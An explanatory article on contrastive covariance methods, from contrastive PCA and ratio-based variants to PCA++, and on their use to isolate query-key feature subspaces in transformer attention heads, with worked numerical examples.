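# Contrastive covariance: isolating a feature in a neural network by comparing positive and negative pairs

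## What does it mean to isolate a feature by comparing two sets of inputs?

Contrastive covariance is a method for finding where a neural network represents a chosen property of its input. A researcher runs the network on two sets of inputs that differ in that property and as little else as possible, measures how the network's internal values vary together in each set, and subtracts one table of measurements from the other. Ideally, everything the two sets share cancels out, and a standard matrix decomposition of the remainder gives the directions that represent the property. The subtraction dates back at least to contrastive principal component analysis, a data-analysis technique from 2018. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information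 from one word to another.

A small task shows what the method is for. A prompt lists some objects, one fruit among them, and ends by requesting the fruit. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers of the language model Llama-70B, that concentrate on the fruit at the last token of such a prompt. They recorded the vector that these heads compute there, ran the model on a second prompt that requested a vehicle from a different list, and put the recorded vector in place of the new one. The model then picked the item that fitted the transplanted request in about 86% of test cases. (When the request concerned rhymes instead of kinds of object, the same heads managed about 4%.)

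So that vector contains information about whether something is a fruit. But the transplant replaces the whole vector, so it doesn't show which part holds that information.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

At every layer, a language model computes a list of d numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each activation is a point in a d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this space, such as a category or a truth value.

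The activation at "mango" represents more than the fact that a mango is a fruit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found that its activations represent the length of the current token in characters, the number of characters so far in the line, the line width and the number of characters left. For someone trying to isolate the fruit feature, these are nuisance features, which vary in the data but are irrelevant to the feature being isolated.

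On the usual account, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sets out, a network represents many features in one list of numbers by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read off a feature, we project the activation onto its direction by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. A network can store more features than the space has dimensions, but the features then overlap, which is called superposition. No projection can then read a feature without some interference from the others.

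*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this account as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right. How well it holds depends largely on how one defines the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a network that other researchers trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. Comparing fruits with non-fruits assumes that the network divides them the same way we do.

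A feature may also need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, in calendar order. On any single axis through the circle, days from opposite sides land close together, so the feature needs a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible, meaning genuinely multidimensional, only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A location also takes two dimensions, but it is reducible because it splits into latitude and longitude.

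Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) have since argued in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle is seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them, but those states still lie in a plane.

A good linear prediction is weak evidence that a network stores a feature along one line. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from one projection with an R² of 0.985. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions.

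The goal is to find a feature subspace, the set of directions along which the network encodes the feature. Its rank is the number of independent directions in it, which is one for a feature encoded along a single direction and two for the weekdays.

### Variance and covariance on four points

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the activations for four tokens are (5, 3), (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2). Their mean is (3, 1). Subtracting it leaves the deviations (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

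The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation, which is 2.5 for both coordinates here. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, which is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. It is positive because the coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it, so its rows are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5).

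That is the centred version. The uncentred version skips the subtraction and averages the raw products, which gives the rows (11.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 3.5). The two matrices differ by (9, 3) and (3, 1), which is exactly the mean multiplied by itself, every coordinate with every coordinate. This holds for any set of points:

uncentred covariance = centred covariance + (mean)(mean)ᵀ

The uncentred matrix therefore combines the spread of the points with their mean position. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues call this matrix the "covariance" and acknowledge that the usage is informal. From here on, "covariance" means the uncentred matrix unless preceded by "centred".

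An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. The centred matrix above sends (1, 1) to (4, 4) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so these are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. Each eigenvalue of a centred covariance matrix equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so the four points have four times as much variance along the rising diagonal as across it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these eigenvectors and ranks them by how much the data vary along them.

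Without centring, the matrix's leading eigenvector points about 24 degrees above the horizontal axis, close to the direction of the mean (18 degrees) and far from the diagonal (45 degrees).

The direction of greatest variance in a network's activations can represent something other than the feature one wants. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and seven days, and ran PCA on the activations at the weekday token. The first component carried the time of day, and the second and third carried the weekday. PCA orders directions by variance, which depends on what varies across the prompts. It does not use any information about which feature is of interest, whereas a comparison between two sets of inputs provides that information.

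### Queries, keys and logits

An attention head works on two activations at a time. Call the activation at the current position x_t and the activation at some position it can draw on x_s. The head multiplies the first by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the second by a matrix W_K to get a key:

q = W_Q x_t,  k = W_K x_s

Queries and keys each have d_head coordinates, far fewer than the activations. The score for a query and key, called the logit, is their dot product ℓ = qᵀk, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The head divides the logits for all available positions by √d_head and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales them to add up to 1. The resulting weights determine how much information the head copies from each position. In the fruit task, the query comes from the final token and the keys from the items in the list.

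Substituting the definitions gives

ℓ = x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s

which is bilinear, meaning linear in each activation when the other stays fixed. If both activations are sums of features, the logit is a sum too, with one term for every pairing of a query-side feature with a key-side feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". On the relevant heads, a "Mary" feature in the query pairs with a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and independently of that a "name of aunt or uncle" feature pairs with its counterpart. The cross terms are weak. One logit, a single number, adds up at least two separate reasons for attending, and the number alone does not give them back.

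Real models add two complications. Softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other positions' logits too, so explaining one logit does not fully explain where a head attends. Many models also use rotary position encoding, which changes each query and key according to its token's position. Sen Sharma and colleagues recorded their queries before this step, and the transplants still worked, which suggests that filter heads depend little on position.

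### Cross-covariance and the singular value decomposition

Covariance describes how the coordinates of one vector vary together. Cross-covariance describes how the coordinates of one vector vary with those of another, such as a query and a key. Its uncentred form, E[qkᵀ], is a matrix containing the average product of each query coordinate with each key coordinate. For an attention head, this matrix is d_head by d_head, and the space of all interactions between queries and keys is called the query-key space.

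The invented head in this example has two-dimensional queries and keys and uses two features: whether an item is a fruit or a vehicle, and whether it is in the first or second half of the list. Each row pairs a query with a key that matches it on both features.

| Query and key both encode | Query | Key | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, first half | (2, 11) | (1, 1) | 13 |
| fruit, second half | (10, 5) | (1, −1) | 5 |
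| vehicle, first half | (−10, −5) | (−1, 1) | 5 |
| vehicle, second half | (−2, −11) | (−1, −1) | 13 |

Averaging the products over the four rows gives a cross-covariance matrix with rows (6, −4) and (8, 3). Centring would not change the matrix, because both means are zero. The diagonal adds up to 9, which is also the average logit, because a logit is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and the diagonal entries are the averages of those products.

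The four entries do not look like a fruit feature and a position feature. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, gets them out. It splits any matrix into pairs of directions, one for each side, with a strength for each pair, its singular value. Multiply the matrix by the key direction (1, 0) and the result is (6, 8), which is 10 times the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Multiply it by (0, 1) and the result is (−4, 3), or 5 times (−0.8, 0.6). The two key directions are at right angles, and so are the two query directions, which is what an SVD requires. Its output is therefore:

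- strength 10: query direction (0.6, 0.8) with key direction (1, 0)
- strength 5: query direction (−0.8, 0.6) with key direction (0, 1)

The table shows that the stronger pair is the fruit feature. The first key coordinate is 1 for fruits and −1 for vehicles, and each query's projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is 10 for fruits and −10 for vehicles. Eigenvectors would not have helped, because an eigenvector gives the same direction for queries and keys, and this matrix has no real eigenvectors.

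The singular values can also be used to estimate rank. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues use the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99% of the total. Here the squares are 100 and 25, so the first value accounts for only 80% of the total and the estimated rank is two.

Two is the correct rank for both features together, but the goal is to isolate one. The SVD returned everything that queries and keys share, ordered by strength but unlabeled. We could identify the first pair of singular vectors as fruit only by using the table. If the two features had been equally strong, the SVD could have returned any rotated mixture of fruit and position.

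### What one can subtract

To isolate a feature, a researcher builds a positive condition, in which the feature is present or matches, and a negative condition, in which it is absent or does not match. The best data consist of contrast pairs, with one input from each condition, that are alike in everything else the researcher can hold fixed. The researcher then chooses a quantity to compute in each condition and subtracts one result from the other.

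The simplest statistic to compare is the average activation. The difference between the two conditions' averages, called the mean difference, gives the direction in which the typical activation moves when the feature is present. It is always a single direction, whatever the rank of the feature. Suppose the positive sentences mention all seven weekdays equally often and the negative ones all mention Monday. The mean difference then points from Monday to the middle of the circle and does not capture the plane in which the other six days differ.

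The covariance of one vector does reveal that plane, because the activations spread out in it in the positive condition and hardly at all in the negative one. Subtracting the covariances gives the directions along which activations vary more in one condition than in the other. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compare one target class, such as an emotion, with the average of the other classes in this way. They measure every class from a common centre instead of its own mean. By the identity for uncentred covariance, each matrix then includes both the variation within the class and a term for the displacement of the class mean from that centre, so the comparison also reflects shifts in the average.

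Neither quantity can detect a feature that lies only in how queries and keys are paired. In the invented head, if we pair each fruit query with the vehicle key from the same half of the list, and each vehicle query with the fruit key, the four queries and four keys don't change. Every average and one-vector covariance therefore stays the same, and their differences between the conditions are zero. The cross-covariance changes because it depends on the pairing. Its difference between the conditions shows which query and key directions vary together more when the feature matches than when it does not.

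For an attention head that is the relevant question, since the logit itself depends on a query and a key together. With C⁺ and C⁻ for the matrices in the positive and negative conditions, the contrastive covariance is

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

whether the matrices describe one vector or two. In the fruit task, C⁺ pairs the final token's query with the keys of the fruits, and C⁻ pairs the same query with the keys of everything else in the list.

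## How does subtracting one covariance from another remove what the two sets share?

Suppose each activation in the positive condition is a sum x = s + f, where f carries the chosen feature and s carries everything else. Multiplying out gives the covariance:

E[xxᵀ] = E[ssᵀ] + E[ffᵀ] + E[sfᵀ] + E[fsᵀ]

The last two terms vanish if s and f are uncorrelated and at least one of them averages to zero. If the activations in the negative condition consist only of a part with the same covariance as s, subtracting their covariance leaves E[ffᵀ], which describes the feature alone. The shared parts need to match only in their average products, so individual activations in the two conditions don't have to resemble each other.

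Real data satisfy this approximately at best. If the fruits in a set of prompts tend to have longer names than the other items, word length also differs between the conditions, so the subtraction does not remove it.

### Contrastive principal component analysis

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, turned this subtraction into a general tool for exploring data. They start from a target dataset, which contains the structure of interest, and a background dataset, which contains only the structure they want to remove. They centre each set on its own mean, compute the two covariance matrices, and look for the unit vector v that maximises

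vᵀC_target v − α vᵀC_background v

The first term is the variance of the target data along v. The second is the variance of the background data along v, multiplied by a weight α ≥ 0 that the analyst chooses. The best v is the leading eigenvector of C_target − αC_background, and the following eigenvectors give further directions at right angles to it. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025), a review of such methods, calls this weighted difference the "contrastive covariance matrix". In the ΔC defined above, α is 1.

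For an example, take three coordinates that vary independently, so that both matrices are diagonal and the axes are the eigenvectors.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variance | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Background variance | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference, α = 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference, α = 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Difference, α = 2 | −10 | 1 | −1 |

Ordinary PCA on the target data ranks axis 1 first, even though the background varies just as much along it. Axis 2 moves ahead of axis 1 when α is greater than 7/9, because 3 − α then exceeds 10 − 10α. At α = 1, the variances along axes 1 and 3 cancel exactly, leaving only axis 2.

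In this example, the two sets may have the same mean, in which case subtracting one mean from the other would give zero and miss the feature. Abid and colleagues centre each set separately, so their version cannot detect a feature that only shifts the mean, which a difference in means would detect. Subtracting uncentred covariances can also detect such a feature.

The difference of two covariance matrices can have negative eigenvalues, although a covariance matrix itself can't, because variances are never negative. At α = 1, a negative eigenvalue marks a direction along which the background varies more than the target. This interpretation is not reliable at other weights. In the bottom row of the table, axis 1 gets −10 even though its variance is the same in both sets. De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized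 contrastive PCA* that when α is above 1, the directions of highest variance get negative eigenvalues and appear to belong to the background.

Abid and colleagues tested the method on images with known structure. They superimposed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass to make 5,000 target images of 28 by 28 pixels, and used other grass photographs, without digits, as the background. Ordinary PCA did not separate the zeros from the ones, since most of the pixel variation came from the grass. With α = 2, contrastive PCA separated the images into two clusters, one for each digit, without using labels. The first component had positive weights on pixels where a one usually lies, negative weights where a zero lies, and small weights nearly everywhere else. Photographs of the sky worked about as well as grass for the background, so the structure in the background doesn't need to match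 that in the target images exactly.

Superimposing a digit on a photograph comes close to the sum x = s + f, so this is an easy test for the method. The component it finds distinguishes zeros from ones, both of which are in the target set. A classifier trained to tell target images from background images would instead look for a direction that separates images with a digit from images without one, which Abid and colleagues explicitly say is not their goal.

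### How much to subtract

With α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA on the target data. As α grows, it increasingly favors directions with low background variance. In the limit, it runs PCA on the target data only within the background's null space, the directions along which the background does not vary.

The background in the table varies along every axis, so it has no null space, and a very large α favours the axis with the smallest background variance. Axes 2 and 3 tie at 1, and axis 2 ranks higher because its target variance is larger. If the background variance of axis 3 were 0.5, axis 3 would rank first at any α above 4, even though its target variance is only 1.

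A null space can also result from having too few samples. After centring, 500 activations span at most 499 dimensions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions the background would appear to have zero variance along thousands of directions. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, describes this problem in a nonlinear variant that maps the data into a much larger space. The method does not penalise directions in the null space, so subtracting the background cancelled little.

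They also prove that the leading directions found across all positive values of the weight α are all of the "most contrastive" directions and no others. One direction is more contrastive than another if it has at least as much target variance and no more background variance, with a strict advantage on at least one of the two. A direction is most contrastive if no other direction is more contrastive than it.

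If we plot each direction as a point, with its target variance on the horizontal axis and its background variance on the vertical axis, the most contrastive directions lie along the lower-right edge of the region these points fill. A given α selects the point where a line of slope 1/α touches that edge. In the example, the three axes are at (10, 10), (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the other directions fill the triangle between them. The lower-right edge runs from (3, 1) to (10, 10) and has slope 9/7, which gives the threshold of 7/9.

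Under this guarantee, a direction can be "most contrastive" without differing between the two sets at all. Axis 1 qualifies because no other direction has as much target variance, while axis 3 is excluded because axis 2 beats it. The result depends on α, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose it.

Abid and colleagues compute the leading directions for 40 values of α between 0.1 and 1,000, group the subspaces that nearly coincide, and show the analyst one plot from each group. They argue that several of the plots can be informative. In an artificial dataset with four subgroups, one value of α split the subgroups one way, a larger value split them another way, and a value in between separated all four.

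De Oliveira and colleagues are less satisfied with this, because the procedure gives the analyst no way to tell which plot to believe. They first attribute the need for a weight other than 1 to sampling error, which is larger for larger variances. In the table's example, with 100 normally distributed samples in each set, the difference between the two estimated variances on axis 1 has a standard deviation of about 2, which is as large as the real difference on axis 2. Raising α to 2 lowers the value on axis 1 to around −10, so sampling error is unlikely to make that axis look important.

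Their simulation shows the same effect at a larger scale. They gave one condition twice the variance of the other along two low-variance dimensions out of many. With 100,000 samples, plain subtraction found the two dimensions. With 1,000 samples it failed, because the errors in the high-variance dimensions exceeded the true difference. A weight of α = 2 then gave the correct answer, while other weights gave wrong answers that looked equally plausible. In a second simulation, α = 2.6 worked, but 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

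Their test on photographs of faces seems to me the more damaging one. The target set contained happy and angry faces and the background set contained neutral faces of the same people, so the method should have found facial expression. The automatic procedure selected two weights. At α = 1.7, the leading direction separated happy from angry faces. At α = 0.2, the faces formed two even cleaner clusters, but these reflected skin colour, which both sets shared. Someone without the labels would probably have wrongly chosen the plot for α = 0.2.

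### Dividing instead of subtracting

One way to get rid of α is to maximise the ratio of the two variances:

vᵀC_target v / vᵀC_background v

The solutions satisfy C_target v = λC_background v, a generalised eigenproblem in which λ is the ratio. The ratios for the three axes in the example are 1, 3 and 1, so the method picks axis 2 without needing a weight. Wang, Chen and Giannakis (2017) proposed this method as discriminative PCA in *DPCA*. On protein measurements from mice with Down syndrome, with healthy mice as the background, it separated the animals that had received a drug from those that had not. Contrastive PCA could also separate them at two of the weights that its automatic procedure selected, but it took 15 times as long, so the advantage of discriminative PCA was mainly convenience.

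Chen, Wang and Giannakis (2018) show in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Discriminative Analytics of Multiple Datasets* that the two forms have the same leading direction when α equals the largest ratio. In the example, the largest ratio is 3, and α = 3 gives differences of −20, 0 and −2. Repeated subtraction, as in *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning* (2020), also reaches this weight. It starts with α = 0, which selects axis 1, where the variance ratio is 1. That ratio becomes the next α, which selects axis 2, where the ratio is 3. Setting α = 3 selects axis 2 again, so the procedure stops.

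The ratio form is much older than contrastive PCA. In 1970, Keinosuke Fukunaga and Warren Koontz added the covariance matrices of two classes and rescaled the data so that the sum became the identity matrix. The two rescaled matrices have the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues along each eigenvector add to 1. A direction that captures a lot of one class's variance therefore captures little of the other's. In the example, the target's shares along the three axes are 10/20, 3/4 and 1/2, so axis 2 again has the largest.

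Researchers who analyse brain signals have used the same calculation since the 1990s under the name common spatial patterns. They record electrical activity at many electrodes while a person imagines moving, say, the left or right hand. They then look for weighted combinations of electrodes whose signal varies strongly in one condition and weakly in the other. After filtering, the signals average roughly zero in both conditions, so comparing their means would not distinguish the two.

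To compare two conditions on equal terms, De Oliveira and colleagues prefer to divide the difference of the variances by their sum, which gives 0, 0.5 and 0 here. This index is twice Fukunaga and Koontz's share, minus 1. As long as the background varies in every direction, the plain ratio, the share and this index have the same eigenvectors in the same order, and only the scale of the eigenvalues changes. *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II* (Jackson, Carilli and Pachter, 2026) treats contrastive PCA problems in general as ratios of this type, and extends them to data with a spatial layout and to data that consist of whole curves.

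The drawback of dividing is that it ignores how large the variances are. Add a fourth axis to the example with a target variance of 0.05 and a background variance of 0.01. Its ratio is 5, so it ranks above axis 2, although it accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in the target. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) raises this objection to the ratio form, and also calls the way contrastive PCA mixes the two matrices somewhat arbitrary. The ratio also becomes unstable when the background variance along some direction is almost zero. De Oliveira and colleagues say that this occurs whenever there are fewer samples than features or the features are strongly correlated, and their software drops the dimensions without variance before it divides.

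Network activations have thousands of coordinates, many of them correlated, so applying the ratio form to them requires choosing which directions to drop. This choice partly replaces the choice of α. The variant in *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) keeps an explicit weight, but its results are less sensitive to the exact value than those of the original method.

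### Noise, and pairs that share a signal

Neither form models noise. Contrastive PCA treats its estimated covariances as if they were exact. Abid and colleagues show that the error in the leading direction scales as √(d/min(n, m)), where d is the number of coordinates and n and m are the sizes of the two sets. Four times as many coordinates therefore require about four times as many samples for the same accuracy. This is no worse than ordinary PCA, but it favours spaces with few coordinates. *Joint estimation of high-dimensional spiked covariance matrices via a partially shared subspace* (2026) criticises contrastive methods for lacking rigorous guarantees when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples.

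*Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2020) replaces the subtraction with a statistical model that includes a noise term. Its test added random noise of increasing variance to every measurement in both sets of the mouse protein data. Both methods separated the subgroups less well as the noise grew, but the probabilistic version separated them better at the higher noise levels. The model is useful against noise that is independent in each coordinate, but it is less clear that it helps when the noise has structure, as the grass in the digit images does.

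Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, deal with structured noise by using different data. Instead of a target and a background, they have matched positive pairs, two observations with the same signal but independent backgrounds:

x = Aw + Bh + ε,  x⁺ = Aw + Bh′ + ε′

Here w is the shared signal, h and h′ are the two backgrounds, and ε and ε′ are noise. The matrices A and B determine the directions in which signal and background appear. Because h, h′, ε and ε′ are all independent with mean zero, the background and noise terms average to zero, and the cross-covariance E[xx⁺ᵀ] is AAᵀ, with no background dataset needed.

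The shared part cancels on average, but with a finite number of pairs, a strong background leaves a large residue. Wu and colleagues use, for example, one signal direction with variance 10, one background direction with variance 500, and 500 pairs. The estimated cross-covariance along the background direction should be zero, but its random error is about 500/√500, or 22, which is larger than the signal. Taking the leading eigenvectors, a baseline they call PCA+, can therefore return the background.

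PCA++ adds the constraint that the covariance of the projected data is the identity matrix. This again leads to a generalised eigenproblem, S⁺v = λSv, where S⁺ is the symmetrised cross-covariance and S is the ordinary covariance of x. The constraint divides each direction's shared variance by its total variance. The background's error of 22 becomes about 0.04, while the signal gets 10/11, or about 0.9.

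In a simulation with 500 pairs, 200 dimensions, five signal directions and a strong background, both ordinary PCA and PCA+ had an error of 0.999 on a scale where 1 means total failure. PCA++ had an error of 0.225. With a milder background, the advantage of PCA++ over PCA+ depended on the amount of data. PCA+ had an error of 0.713 at 500 pairs, but with 5,000 pairs in 2,000 dimensions its error was 0.222, compared with 0.212 for PCA++.

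A reviewer suggested to Wu and colleagues that contrastive PCA could also solve their problem, with the half-sums (x + x⁺)/2 as the target and the half-differences (x − x⁺)/2 as the background. Only the half-sums contain the signal, while background and noise contribute equally to both, so subtracting the covariances leaves AAᵀ. Wu and colleagues tested this with α = 1 at ten ratios of dimensions to samples. Under a moderate background, contrastive PCA's error fluctuated between 0.28 and 1.00, while that of PCA++ stayed between 0.13 and 0.42. Under a strong background, contrastive PCA's error never fell below 0.94.

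Multiplying out the half-sums and half-differences gives exactly S⁺ in any sample, so the reviewer's method at α = 1 is identical to PCA+. The experiment is therefore further evidence that PCA+ is fragile, and it shows that PCA++ does better because of its division. Wu and colleagues blame the method's poor result on subtracting two large, noisy matrices, but the experiment doesn't show that subtraction is worse than working from the cross-covariance directly.

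They also tried cPCA++, a ratio method from *Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction* (2019) that is unrelated to PCA++ despite the name. It divides by the covariance of the half-differences, and it failed at every setting. Wu and colleagues point out that stabilising it by keeping only the strongest background directions would not help, because the half-differences contain no signal, so this step would discard the signal.

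PCA++ also has a setting to choose. In high dimensions, it has to replace S with an approximation built from a chosen number of S's strongest directions. Without this step, it became erratic once there were more dimensions than samples. In several of the simulations, Wu and colleagues kept ten directions, the true number of signal and background directions combined. Keeping a tenth of all dimensions worked well in another test, so the method may not need the exact number.

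The pairs are a more serious requirement. Contrastive PCA needs a background set that lacks the chosen feature but otherwise resembles the target. PCA++ needs pairs that share only the chosen feature, because it treats everything the two members share as signal. For the invented attention head, it would treat both fruit and position as signal, so isolating one of them would still require a negative condition.

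## How does contrastive covariance separate the features that make a query match a key?

To find which features make a query match a key, Lee and colleagues compare two keys for the same query. One key matches the query in the chosen feature and the other does not, but the keys are otherwise alike. Over many such triplets, the matching keys give C⁺ and the mismatching keys give C⁻. Lee and colleagues published the method in February 2026 and later presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

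Nobody knows in advance which features the method should find in a language model. Lee and colleagues therefore tested it first on small attention heads, which they trained on a task with features they had designed.

### A retrieval task with known features

An attention head receives 16 vectors, each containing a payload, which is one of ten possible labels. It also receives a selector vector that indicates which of the 16 to look up. The head has to output the selected vector's label.

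Each payload vector has 32 coordinates and is a sum of four parts:

x_i = A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + A_y e_y + ε

The hidden variables z₁ and z₂ are lists of random signs, each +1 or −1, with lengths r₁ and r₂. The vector e_y encodes the label as a 1 in one of ten places, and ε is random noise. The matrices A₁, A₂ and A_y determine the directions in which the variables and the label appear. Lee and colleagues filled these matrices with random numbers once and kept them fixed.

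To make the selector, they picked one of the 16 positions at random, took its z₁ and z₂, and embedded them with two different random matrices:

x_q = B₁z₁ + B₂z₂ + ε_q

The selector contains no label. It shares its hidden variables with the target, but they lie along different directions in the two vectors, so the head can't find the target by its similarity to the selector. The head has to learn a W_Q and a W_K that align the two sets of directions. In the fruit task, z₁ might correspond to an item's category and z₂ to its position in the list.

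The head computes its query from the selector and its keys from the payload vectors. It then uses the attention weights to average information from the 16 positions, and a final matrix turns this average into scores for the ten labels. Lee and colleagues trained the head only to predict the correct label. They gave it no direct supervision on z₁ and z₂, although matching on them is the only way to find the right position.

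A second version of the task replaces the signs with values from a standard normal distribution. In both versions, Lee and colleagues trained heads with 8 dimensions for ranks r₁ and r₂ between 2 and 6, and heads with 16 dimensions for ranks between 4 and 12.

The reported accuracy is 99%, except on the continuous task with 8 dimensions, where it fell to around 85%. One likely reason is that a dot product grows with the length of the key, so a long key that points in roughly the right direction can score higher than the exact match.

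The 99% figure is puzzling for the smallest sign vectors. With r₁ = r₂ = 2, there are only 16 sign combinations for 16 positions. If the positions get their signs independently, several of them often share the target's combination, and no head could exceed about 70%. Either the sampling avoided duplicates or the 99% figure doesn't cover the smallest settings.

### One query, two keys

Take a query with values z₁ and z₂, and suppose z₁ is the feature to isolate. The positive key contains the same z₁, and the negative key contains some other value, z₁′. Both keys contain the same randomly drawn value of the other variable, z̃₂. Leaving out labels and noise for the moment, the three vectors are

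q = W_Q(B₁z₁ + B₂z₂)

k⁺ = W_K(A₁z₁ + A₂z̃₂)

k⁻ = W_K(A₁z₁′ + A₂z̃₂)

The matrices are the same for every triplet, so they factor out of the average. This leaves a table of average products with four blocks, one for each pairing of a query variable with a key variable.

| Query variable and key variable | Positive condition | Negative condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ with z₁ | E[z₁z₁ᵀ] | E[z₁z₁′ᵀ] | E[z₁z₁ᵀ] − E[z₁z₁′ᵀ] |
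| z₁ with z₂ | E[z₁z̃₂ᵀ] | E[z₁z̃₂ᵀ] | 0 |
| z₂ with z₁ | E[z₂z₁ᵀ] | E[z₂z₁′ᵀ] | 0, under assumptions |
| z₂ with z₂ | E[z₂z̃₂ᵀ] | E[z₂z̃₂ᵀ] | 0 |

The two blocks with z̃₂ cancel because the two keys share it. ΔC equals E[q(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ], and z̃₂ drops out of k⁺ − k⁻ in every triplet, so the cancellation needs no statistical assumption and is exact even in a small sample. If the two keys had different values of z₂, the result would depend on how those values relate to the query, which is determined by how the pairs are chosen.

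The remaining cross block, between z₂ and z₁, disappears only on average. Lee and colleagues assume that z₁ and z₂ are independent and have mean zero, so E[z₂z₁ᵀ] and E[z₂z₁′ᵀ] are both zero.

They also assume that W_K A_y ≈ 0, meaning that the keys carry no payload information. This is plausible because the label doesn't help the head find the right position, but the derivation doesn't need this assumption. The labels and the noise are independent of the query, which has mean zero, so their products with the query average to zero and only add sampling error.

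One block survives:

ΔC = W_Q B₁ (E[z₁z₁ᵀ] − E[z₁z₁′ᵀ]) A₁ᵀ W_Kᵀ

In the invented head with the fruit and position features, pairing each query with the key that matches it on both features gave a cross-covariance C⁺ with rows (6, −4) and (8, 3). Exchanging the fruit and vehicle keys within each half of the list changes the sign of the first key coordinate, so C⁻ has rows (−6, −4) and (−8, 3). The difference C⁺ − C⁻ has rows (12, 0) and (16, 0).

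Its SVD has a single pair of directions, the query direction (0.6, 0.8) and the key direction (1, 0), with strength 20. This is the fruit pair from before, and the position pair is gone. The result would be just as clear if the two features had been equally strong.

Independence matters here too. Suppose that three quarters of the queries for fruits concern the first half of the list, and three quarters of the queries for vehicles concern the second half. The average product of the two features is then 0.5 instead of zero, and ΔC has rows (8, 0) and (19, 0). The key direction is still exactly (1, 0), because the two keys in each triplet share their position, but the query direction tilts by about 14 degrees towards the position feature. In this design, a correlation between the features distorts only the query direction, and the rank doesn't reveal the distortion because it is still 1.

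### What the surviving block contains

For random signs, E[z₁z₁ᵀ] is the identity matrix I, because each entry multiplied by itself gives 1 and the products of different entries average to zero.

The mismatch term is not quite zero, because z₁′ can take any value except z₁. There are 2^r sign vectors of length r, and together they add up to zero, since each has an opposite. Without z₁, the others must add up to −z₁, so their average is −z₁/(2^r − 1). This gives

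E[z₁z₁′ᵀ] = −I/(2^r − 1)

and the surviving block is

I + I/(2^r − 1) = I · 2^r/(2^r − 1)

For r = 1, the only alternative to +1 is −1, and the block equals 2, which is why the strength in the invented head doubled from 10 to 20. For r = 3 the factor is 8/7, and for r = 12 it exceeds 1 by less than a thousandth. With continuous variables, z₁′ is an independent draw, the mismatch term is zero, and the block is I.

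In every case the block is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it stretches all the directions of z₁ equally. Calling the factor c, the contrastive covariance becomes

ΔC = c (W_Q B₁)(W_K A₁)ᵀ

The entries of z₁ appear in the query along the directions given by the columns of W_Q B₁, and in the key along those given by the columns of W_K A₁. ΔC therefore contains only these two encodings of z₁. The factor c does not change the directions or the estimated rank.

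### Two bases and a rank

The SVD factors ΔC as UΣVᵀ, with the singular values in Σ. The first r₁ columns of U form a basis for the feature subspace in query space, and the first r₁ columns of V form a basis for the feature subspace in key space.

Pan and colleagues (2024) had already applied an SVD to attention in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, using the weight matrix W_QᵀW_K of image models. They could interpret many of the singular vectors, for instance as attention between parts of an object or between foreground and background. Their approach needs no contrasting conditions, but the analyst has to work out afterwards what each pair of directions represents, whereas with ΔC the conditions determine this in advance.

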